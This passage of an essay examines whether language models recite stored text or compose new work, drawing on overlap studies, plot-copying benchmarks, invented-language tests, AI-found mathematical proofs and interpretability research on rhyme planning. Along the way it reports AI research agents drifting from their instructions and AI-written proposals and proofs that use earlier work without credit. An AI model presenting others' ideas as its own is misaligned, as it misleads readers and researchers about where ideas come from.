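Aerni and colleagues also found less overlap in human writing. The typical human text in their comparison contained no run of 50 characters from the web. Film reviews were an exception, with an average overlap of over 7 per cent, higher than for some models. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped by at least 80 per cent, 101 contained word-for-word copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 came from other websites, which was more blatant copying than any of the models did.

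Later studies give less consistent results. Padmakumar and colleagues took runs of text from answers written by OLMo, an open model, and by people, and searched for them in OLMo's training text. The table shows the share of runs that did not appear there.

| Text | Runs of 4 | Runs of 5 | Runs of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions to practical problems | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Solutions by OLMo 7B after post-training | 30% | 56% | 78% |
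| Human lines of verse | 19% | 36% | 46% |
| Lines by OLMo 7B after post-training | 40% | 71% | 87% |

OLMo's solutions were nearly as novel as the human ones, and its verse was far more novel than the human verse. The novelty figures for the human verse are suspiciously low, perhaps because some of the lines were already in the corpus. Padmakumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models generally write less novel text than people, but their definition of novelty combines runs of words not found in the corpus with a quality score, and the models' solutions scored lower mainly because of quality.

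*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite order from the Creativity Index. In all five kinds of writing it examined, human text had the most overlap with the corpus, base models had less, and post-trained models had the least. The gap was widest where the corpus contained texts closely related to the test material, as with news articles and scientific abstracts. News reports of the same press conference, for example, overlap when they use the same quotes. Whether people or models appear to copy more thus depends heavily on what is in the corpus, and no study has settled which of them copies more.

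The effect of post-training is disputed too. Lu and colleagues found that post-training lowered the Creativity Index by 30 per cent. Padmakumar and colleagues found more unseen runs after post-training, and suggest that the results may differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general web corpus instead of the models' training data.

Models also differ in how much they copy. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (2026) compared particular people's reviews with reviews that models wrote in those people's styles. Two sets of the human reviews shared 58 sentences, since people repeat themselves. Claude Opus's imitations shared only 11 to 17 sentences with the originals, while Gemini 3 Pro's shared about 700.

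### Novel phrases and good ones

Random typing would get a perfect score for n-gram novelty, so the score isn't a measure of creativity, although it is sometimes used as one. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from *The New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models. The researchers called an expression creative only if the writer judged that it made sense by itself, suited its context and was original. They collected 8,618 annotations and compared them with a score for how improbable each expression was, given the phrases in the model's corpus.

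Novel expressions were more likely to be creative, but the writers judged only about 9 per cent of the most novel quarter to be creative. This low share is less surprising given that they rated only about 7 per cent of all the expressions as original. It is more telling that a quarter of the creative expressions were of below-average novelty. One writer found the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" vivid and full of foreboding in context, although its individual phrases are ordinary.

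In the OLMo models' text, the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to suit its context. Human text showed no such pattern. A small follow-up with stronger models found the same problem. For example, GPT-5 had a character say his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a new phrase that the writers thought didn't work. Low overlap between a model's text and its corpus may therefore reflect either good writing or strained phrasing.

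The Creativity Index has a similar problem outside fiction, since a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the index separated human stories from machine-written ones, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.53. But it barely separated unconventional solutions to practical problems (0.76) from conventional ones (0.75), and the introductions of accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71.

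### Borrowed patterns, plots and ideas

An old idea can also be expressed in new words. A judge in a 1930 American copyright case, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, observed that if the law protected only the exact text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". N-gram counts have the same limitation, because they miss copying when the wording has been changed.

Comparisons of exact wording miss repeated grammar. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both consist of an article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective and noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call such a pattern a template if it recurs often in a set of texts. They found 76 per cent of the templates from model text, and 35 per cent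 of those from human text, among the 50,000 most common six-word grammatical patterns in a sample of the pretraining data. This shows that models favour common constructions, but not that they took a construction from any particular author.

Paraphrase is harder to detect. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the passages in a model's corpus closest in meaning to what it wrote. They divided the similarity by the typical figure for new human text, so a score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as new human writing typically is. When small models called SmolLM continued a human document, they scored about 1, and a newer version scored slightly higher. Without a prompt, both versions wrote text closer to their corpora, much as in the tests by Barmina and colleagues. These models have at most 1.7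 billion parameters, so a larger model might behave differently.

Models can also copy plots. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) listed about twenty main events from each of 118 copyrighted novels with published study guides. They gave models the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked for an original story. A story counted as copying if it passed a threshold of five events from the novel or three characters the prompt had not named.

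The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 copied characters in 15.6 per cent of its stories, compared with 4.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. The share of stories that copied events also more than doubled, from 2.3 per cent. In a separate test, which gave the models a passage from a novel to continue, near-exact copying rose from 0.2 to 10.5 per cent. Copying of wording and copying of content do not always rise together, since GPT-4 copied less of the wording than its predecessor but more of the content. A filter that stopped models from repeating exact runs of words did nothing to stop them from repeating plots.

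A model given a story that begins like *Harry Potter* may continue it with more *Harry Potter*, which is what many users want. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the requests for fiction it studied as requests for fan fiction, which borrows its characters by definition. A model that used another author's characters in such a story would be following instructions. The copying that matters here is the kind that users would not expect when they ask for an original story.

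Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts found that 24 per cent copied earlier work without credit, either matching one paper's method step by step or taking a large part of their method from two or three papers. The earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure was 36 per cent when it included claims that could not be confirmed because no author could be reached. Automated checks had passed the copied proposals. In an earlier study, experts who were not looking for plagiarism had rated proposals from the same system as more novel than human ones.

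This is good evidence for the critics' suspicion that impressive machine writing may have an untraced source. But the system that wrote most of the proposals first searched for related papers, so it may have taken some ideas from the search results instead of from anything the model had stored. The study also included no human proposals, and experts told to presume plagiarism would probably have found some in those too. And a system that could only return stored text could not have rewritten an old method so thoroughly that a plagiarism detector missed it.

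Even an exact match does not prove copying. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes seconds to find where phrases from OLMo's output appear in its 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. When OLMo wrote a story in the manner of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction, though many people have written the same words in other contexts. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not mean the document caused the model to write the phrase.

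### Ready-made phrases in speech and song

Some copying seems unavoidable. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a way to train models not to repeat their pretraining text. In one model, the method reduced the overlap in runs of 11 from 16.8 to 12.3 per cent but hardly changed the overlap in runs of five. Anyone who writes ordinary English reuses many short phrases.

In *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle* (2000), Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren searched samples of English by hand for prefabs, which are combinations of words that speakers prefer by convention to others that would have meant the same. English speakers say "strong tea", for instance, and would understand "powerful tea" but not say it. Erman and Warren estimated that prefabs made up about 59 per cent of the spoken text and 52 per cent of the written. Deciding what counts as a prefab takes judgment, so other linguists might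 have arrived at different totals. These figures also can't be compared with the overlap rates for models, which measure something else. But they make it hard to argue that a text built largely from ready-made phrases must come from something that can't write.

A striking human case comes from Yugoslavia, where Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded singers of epic songs in the 1930s. The singers, many of whom could not read, performed songs of thousands of lines at speed, in a fixed metre of ten syllables to the line. Lord explained in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that they composed each song as they sang it instead of memorizing it. They drew on their knowledge of the story, a set of standard scenes such as the assembly or the arming of the hero, and a large stock of formulas, phrases that express a common idea in a form that fits the metre. They made the song longer or shorter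 to suit the audience.

One singer, Demail Zogić, insisted that he could repeat another man's song word for word after hearing it once. Recordings of the two men show that he instead told the same story in his own lines, which was apparently what he meant by the same words. Parry also had Avdo Međedović listen to an unfamiliar song of 2,294 lines. Međedović then sang it in 6,313 lines, adding description and feeling that the first singer had left out.

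Lord observed that a young singer learns by listening for years and then by trying to sing. He picks up his elders' phrases and the patterns behind them, and by putting a new word into an old pattern he can make a phrase he has never heard. Lord contrasted singers of this kind, such as Međedović, with others who learned their songs from printed books and recited a fixed text, as Sabinus's slaves did. He did not regard the reciters as composers at all.

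### Shalizi's argument

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, cites Lord's book in a talk that applies the idea of formulas to language models. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues as follows:

1. Generative AI retrieves and synthesizes information.
2. It generates by means of formulas.
3. Much of human culture is formulaic too, and there is nothing wrong with that.
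4. Formulas are traditions.
5. So generative AI is mechanized tradition.

Shalizi uses "formulas" to mean templates, conventions, genres and stereotypes as well as fixed phrases. He grants that models produce text they could never have memorized. His earlier essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), explains that formulas save effort for authors, as they do for singers of epics, and for readers. A chemist can easily check which reagents a paper used because every paper lists them in the same place. People learn these forms by immersing themselves in examples and trying to make their own, ideally with someone more experienced to correct them.

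Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored up. Barzun's example is the alphabet. Inventing it took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. In Shalizi's view, models give us access to stored intellect but have no intelligence of their own. He says they are not agents and do not reason or plan. When someone uses a chatbot to write a job application, the model connects the applicant with the people who wrote hundreds of earlier applications.

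The argument is persuasive about how much models owe to other people's writing. Whether it counts against their skill depends on what a formula is. If a formula is a fixed string of words, the critics are right about retrieval, but studies of ordinary prompts rarely find long copied strings. If it is a pattern, such as the usual order of a job application, a model that retrieves it still has to find words that fit the pattern, the applicant and the job. Shalizi calls this synthesis, and any skill would lie there.

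Shalizi supports the first step with research by Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how strongly individual training documents influenced a model's responses. But a document can influence a response without the model retrieving it. With the right instruments, one could presumably trace a novelist's sentences to the books she read at school, but that wouldn't show that she had looked them up. Similarly, Barzun's alphabet is stored intellect if anything is, and every good writer in English has used it without retrieving sentences from it.

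Lord's singers needed a large stock of formulas to compose ten-syllable lines at the speed they did, so using formulas was part of their skill. Critics therefore cannot conclude that models do not know how to write just because they use formulas. But the singers' example does not prove the defenders' claim that models have the skill. Shalizi suspects that models may have only the outward forms of a tradition, without what those forms mean to the people who use them.

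A village singer learned from perhaps a few dozen older men, so a new story soon took him beyond anything he had heard. A model learns from trillions of words, and a request that seems unusual to the person making it may have hundreds of close precedents among them. Fluency with formulas is therefore weaker evidence of skill in a model than it was in Međedović, unless the request has no close match in the training text.

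## Can models write what no stored text could supply?

Almost every everyday request has a close match somewhere in trillions of words of training text, so researchers have to construct requests that don't. They choose a task whose right answer does not appear in the training text, or one where following the text's usual patterns leads to a wrong answer. They have to rule out contamination, because a model that has already seen the questions or answers could pass by recall. They also compare the results with those on a familiar version of the task, because a model that fails the unusual version may be bad at tasks of that kind. If it does well on the familiar version but fails the unusual one, it was probably relying on what it had seen.

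### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Addition in base nine, where "10" stands for nine, is a good example. To add 27 and 62, we first add the right column. Seven and two make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left column, two, six and the carried 1 also make nine, which gives another 0 and a 1 to carry, so the answer is 100. Almost every sum in a corpus is in base ten, where the answer is 89. A model that merely recited would answer 89, which isn't a possible number in base nine because base nine has no digit 9.

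In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models arithmetic of this kind along with other altered tasks, such as chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. They also asked simple questions to check that the models understood each change, and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, usually did. But GPT-4 and the other models did much worse on the altered tasks than on the familiar ones, even when asked to reason step by step. In most cases they still did better than chance.

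A model that had only stored sums would get nearly everything in base nine wrong, while one with a fully general grasp of addition would do about as well in base nine as in base ten. The models fell in between, but so do people. A British driver in France knows which side to drive on and may still look the wrong way at a junction. A drop in performance shows that practice on the familiar version helped, as it does with most skills. Only a collapse would suggest that the model had only stored sums to draw on.

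### Five skills in three sentences

*Skill-Mix* (2023) describes a test that creates new writing tasks by combining familiar skills. The tester picks k skills at random from a list of about 100, picks a topic such as gardening or dueling, and asks the model for a text of about three sentences that shows all k skills. The list includes metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias. A text about dueling could show self-serving bias through a duelist who credits his hits to practice and blames his misses on damp powder.

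There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100. With 100 topics, that makes about 7.5 billion possible requests. But this number alone doesn't rule out finding the answers in stored text. If three sentences take about 60 tokens, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 250 billion such passages, or 33 for every request. The argument also depends on the fact that few writers ever use five particular skills in three sentences about dueling.

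Suppose that one passage in 10,000 is about dueling, and that one in 100 shows any given skill, independently of its topic and other skills. With these invented frequencies, each additional skill required makes matching passages 100 times rarer.

| Skills requested | Passages about dueling in the corpus that show all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0025 |

On these figures, only about one in 400 requests for five skills would have a match. Real skills are correlated, since a satirist who uses one device tends to use several, so the true numbers would fall more slowly, but they would still fall with each added skill.

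In a 2023 study, small models struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 was combining skills in ways it had not seen in training. Two language models, GPT-4 itself and Llama 2, did most of the grading, and people checked a sample, so the grading may have been generous.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports a more direct test. The researchers further trained small models on texts by GPT-4 that combined no more than three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills that the researchers had kept out of the extra training. A store of text would have gained only the combinations in the new texts. These models behaved more like Evans's speaker with twenty words, who learns an eleventh name and can use it in ten sentences. They had certainly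 seen metaphors in pretraining, so the extra training may have drawn out an ability they already had, but that would still be an ability to combine skills.

### A language made of digits

A text that combines five skills is still ordinary English. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models for text unlike anything people write. They described invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of the output they wanted. In the hardest task, models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language written in digits and punctuation. The prompt spells out each digit as a word ("eight" means a cat, for instance), so a model cannot copy the digits from it.

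| Part of the answer | How the rules build it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 354 | pronoun + female + possession | her |
| 756 | male parent + female + possession | mother's |
| 8 | cat | cat |
| 95! | to be + past + positive feeling | was happy |

A zero separates words and a dash ends the sentence, so the first sentence becomes `354075608095!-` and the second becomes `3408607095#-`. The digit 5 makes the first two words female but puts the verb into the past tense. A random string of the same length, using only the ten digits and three punctuation marks, would match the whole answer about once in 10^29 attempts.

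The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with "thinking" on, so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and with it off, which made five settings in all. In each setting, they collected 50 outputs for each of seven sets of instructions, most of which came in three wordings.

Qwen with thinking was clearly the best at the digit language. Its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, and it occasionally matched an answer key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama typically scored zero. Qwen without thinking did no better than GPT-4o, although it has the same parameters as Qwen with thinking and so the same stored text. Writing out intermediate steps made the difference, which is hard to explain if success depends on finding the answer in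 stored text.

Zimmerman and colleagues also checked for contamination by searching eight large corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, at most four times in any corpus, and the matches came from an embroidery manual and a programming question about email links. They then tried the task with infini-gram, a system that predicts the next token from the longest match in stored text. In twelve trials with prompts and partial answers, its top-ranked next token belonged to the correct answer once, and it never matched the first three characters of what should have come next.

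These checks can't completely exclude contamination, because OpenAI and Alibaba keep their training data private. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall a fragment of one of the rules weeks after the researchers had tested it. The researchers still think it very unlikely that their rules reached the models in time to affect the results.

A second translation task used made-up words from two invented languages. The ending *-qw* marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it would turn "Mary spoke" into "Mary will speak". All five settings did better than random strings, and GPT-4o and Qwen did best.

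Models might produce odd text just because the prompt contains odd text. To test this, the researchers listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "qj", in two prompts. One told the model to ignore them and write a story in English, and the other asked for a story in a language built from them. The table gives the typical share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list.

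| Request | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English story, with no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An English story, with the list in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| A story in a language built from the list | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

The list had a slight effect when the models only saw it and an enormous effect when they were told to use it. This shows that the models followed an instruction, but it is weak evidence that they composed anything, because nobody can tell whether a page of "vfqj" contains a story.

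In another pair of tasks, models had to write English stories with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with *-qw*. At first they chose extra verbs that were close in meaning to the real ones, with a typical similarity of about 0.9. When the prompt emphasized that the extra verb should feel random, the similarity fell to between 0.17 and 0.34. The models had changed how their words related in meaning, departing from ordinary English usage. But they marked fewer verbs correctly, and GPT-4o sometimes marked the wrong one, as in "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly".

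In some of the stranger failures, Llama repeated its instructions over and over or drifted into what looked like the acknowledgements of a research paper. It is a base model, so it tends to continue a prompt instead of following it. Qwen also sometimes used up all its tokens on thinking and never reached an answer.

The researchers reject only the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, which says that everything a model writes can be explained by which symbols tend to occur together. Correct answers in the digit language are enough to reject it, because they can't be explained that way. The researchers do not claim that models reason or understand as people do. They also point out that performance fell sharply when models couldn't rely on familiar words and spelling, so a model may grasp a rule and still fail to apply it in an unfamiliar form.

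That seems about right, though a sceptic could say that the models had stored something more general than text, such as a routine for applying a list of substitutions. The researchers accept that anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. But a routine that can handle substitutions the model has never seen is not a store of texts.

### A lookup table of tasks

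The economist Tom Cunningham, in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), offers a version of the sceptical view that doesn't depend on stored sentences. He proposes that a model succeeds at a new task when its training data includes "sufficiently similar" ones, and fails otherwise. He thinks models have seen far more than any person but are worse at generalizing from it. The rarity of a task should therefore be a better predictor of whether a model will succeed than of whether a person will.

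Cunningham's example is "chmess", which is chess with the rules slightly changed. A typical person might play chess somewhat better than chmess, but he expects a typical model to play chess far better. He accepts that models can do a rare task if it splits into common ones. For example, hardly anyone has asked a machine to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, but both halves of the request are familiar.

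The theory also predicts that models will tend to fail at long tasks, because a task with many parts is more likely to contain a rare one. Suppose each part has a one per cent chance of being too rare for the model. A task with ten parts then has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such part. That chance falls to 37 per cent with 100 parts and 5 per cent with 300.

The results from altered rules and invented languages fit this theory fairly well. Models did worse as the tasks became less familiar, and the digit language does split into small, ordinary steps such as replacing "cat" with 8. A test of research ability also fits. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes a July 2026 preprint in which researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the questions from two unpublished papers whose findings had been kept off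 the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents showed poor judgment about what was worth publishing and tended to drift from their instructions, among other faults. The test covered only two papers, but the theory predicts failure on long, untidy tasks like this one.

The theory's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently similar". Without a measure of similarity, a supporter can explain any success by saying something like it must have been in the training data, and any failure by saying nothing was. To test the theory, we need a case in which a model succeeds at something very hard that we know nobody had done before.

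### Proofs that nobody had written

No stored text could supply the solution to an open problem in mathematics, as long as the problem really is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, soon showed that the model had only found solutions already published. People with good reason to check had mistaken this retrieval for original work.

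In May 2026, an OpenAI model did solve one. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and in 1946 he conjectured that a grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better arrangement, which gains about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The conjecture had ruled out almost any such gain. Bloom and eight other mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining and verifying the proof. OpenAI reports that the model was general-purpose, and was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem.

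The proof used methods from algebraic number theory that had been standard for decades, though the mathematicians thought it far-fetched to apply them to a problem about points on paper. Bloom suggests that people had missed the proof because they would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised theory well enough to do so. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) objects that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no genuinely new techniques. That is a fair limit on its originality, but most writers also use words that other people invented, and the proof wasn't retrieved, because no text had put those ideas together.

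The local smoothing conjecture is a stronger case. Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991, and it states, roughly, that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) describes it as the top of a hierarchy of four conjectures, each of which implies the one below. At the bottom is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns thin tubes, one for every direction in space, that can slide around but not turn. It limits how small a space the tubes can fill as they get thinner, even when they overlap as much as possible.

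People had proved only parts of this. Mathematicians settled local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 (RBC-Ukraine, *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, 2026). In 2025, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, a proof that a colleague called "once in a century" (Quanta Magazine, *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture*, 2025). On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

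Even a model that had memorized Wang and Zahl's proof could not have produced this result by reciting it. Each conjecture in the hierarchy implies the ones below it, so a proof of the bottom one does not establish the top one, and their proof covered only three dimensions. The Lean check also avoids a problem with tests like *Skill-Mix*, where fluent writing might lead a judge to pass a text that should fail.

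OpenAI's models could not have found their proofs by stitching texts together at random until one passed the check. Random search would eventually produce any short proof, but a proof of only 100 steps, with two plausible options at each, has about 10^30 versions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. A blind search would have cost far more, so the model must have been choosing steps that were likely to lead to a solution.

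Cunningham could reply that each step of a proof resembles steps in thousands of other proofs, so the task splits into common ones. This may well be true, but an open problem doesn't show where to split it, as the request about Bolivia does. Finding manageable steps is most of the work, and nobody had managed it for local smoothing in 35 years. Cunningham could also count "proving a theorem" as a common task, since the corpus contains a great many proofs. His theory could then still be true, but it would no longer describe a lookup table, which has no entries for new cases. We ordinarily call the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind of problem a skill.

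The theory still seems useful as a rough guide to where models are weak. Within a few months of each other, models proved famous conjectures and wrote research papers that deserved rejection. The difficulty of the tasks alone would not predict this. Proofs are plentiful in the training data, and a program can check them, but people seldom write down how they decide what is worth investigating.

### Groundwork without credit

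In October, OpenAI also announced its model's proof that the pure form of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The committee members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work had not received proper credit.

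Scientific American reports a similar, earlier complaint from a mathematician, who said OpenAI's publicity for a result in group theory left out two recent papers that had brought people close to it. The company's own mathematicians had tried to credit those papers in their own paper. OpenAI seeks no academic credit for its October results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says the company has left outside experts to make sure that the researchers whose ideas the models used are credited.

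Missing credit makes a proof look more original than it is, as it did with the research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced to earlier papers. Anyone who has never heard of Balaban will credit the model with his ideas. But his programme was unfinished and did not contain the proof. The model therefore deserves only part of the credit, but it did more than copy. Leaving out Balaban's contribution is also a fault in the writing, because a scholarly argument should tell readers where its ideas come from.

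People also dispute how much the model proved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official statement of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they establish more about the theory. This objection concerns the theorem's importance, and the proof would be new even if the objection were right.

### A correct argument and a readable one

Writing a long proof requires several of the abilities that separate writing from storing text. Every step must be consistent with the earlier ones, and an early result must establish exactly what a later step needs, even if that step is hundreds of pages away. Blending stored examples is not enough, because joining half of one proof to half of another normally proves nothing. A model that can produce a new proof of this length can compose an argument, at least where strict rules determine what follows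 from what.

A model may still explain its argument badly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen found that one of OpenAI's manuscripts covered routine preparations at length, then introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He gets suspicious when people write like that, because they may be hiding something. There was also a Lean proof, but he writes that it gave him no understanding.

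Other readers have had similar trouble. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the flood of papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable. The Yang–Mills committee checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same critical blog, calls those pages "slop". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to make them understandable.

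The written proof may differ from the one the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the prize problems. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Part of the reason may be that Lean checks only whether each step of a proof follows. A proof can pass even if it is dull, hard to follow and doesn't show which of its thousand steps contains the idea. People need an author to choose what to stress, what to leave out and when to remind them of something. Bereiter and Scardamalia's experienced writers worked on those choices and on the ideas together. A letter of condolence consists almost entirely of such choices, and no program can check them the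 way Lean checks a proof.

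## What happens inside a model when it recites and when it composes?

No one could tell from output alone that Block's imaginary machine was retrieving stored text. With a language model, researchers can also record what happens inside the model as it writes, change some of it, and see what the model writes instead.

A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token it processes. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each list, so a single token produces more than 300,000 numbers. These activations depend on the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay the same. At each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components then process each token separately.

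A single number in these lists is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. To test the name, they weaken or strengthen the feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

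Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate part of the model, traced which features led to a given word, and tested their explanation on the model itself. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply recited a stored sentence about Dallas, there would have been no intermediate step to replace. However, the model also had a shortcut that led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

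### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked a rhyme first and written towards it. Anthropic says the researchers had guessed that it did the first.

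They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, through features connected with comparisons, so the planned rhyme affected the middle of the line too.

The researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the rhyming feature, the line ended with "jaguar". They could also make the line end in "green", a word with no connection to carrots, by adding its feature at the line break, but adding it at other tokens had no effect.

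To see how often this worked, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If Claude had chosen the last word only on reaching it, the line would have begun as before and then ended awkwardly. The researchers had imposed the ending, so Claude wasn't simply repeating an earlier poet's plan. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature must have overridden Claude's normal process for choosing a rhyme.

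Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or their method missed some of its plans. They say the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Their study shows that a model can plan a line of verse, but it doesn't measure how often models do.

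### Planning in other models

Claude's parameters are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Several teams have looked for planning in models with public parameters, and their findings depend on the model and on what they count as a plan.

The broadest support comes from *What's the plan?* (2026), in which Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for 85 first lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and separately for 85 with another, such as "pain". They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations of a single token at the end of a new first line. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed.

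A switched rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. If the change in effect makes the first line appear to end in "pain", a model could write most of the second line without a plan and find a rhyme for "pain" only at the end. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words in between. They took the second line alone, deleted its last word and had the model supply a new one. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even with no first line to rhyme with, so the earlier words must have made that rhyme more likely. The rates were similar for lines written under a switched rhyme. For example, one model had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers switched the rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

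Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a coming word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it to fit. In five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they found such planning over very short distances. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model planned like this consistently, and its features for "accountant" were active before it chose the article.

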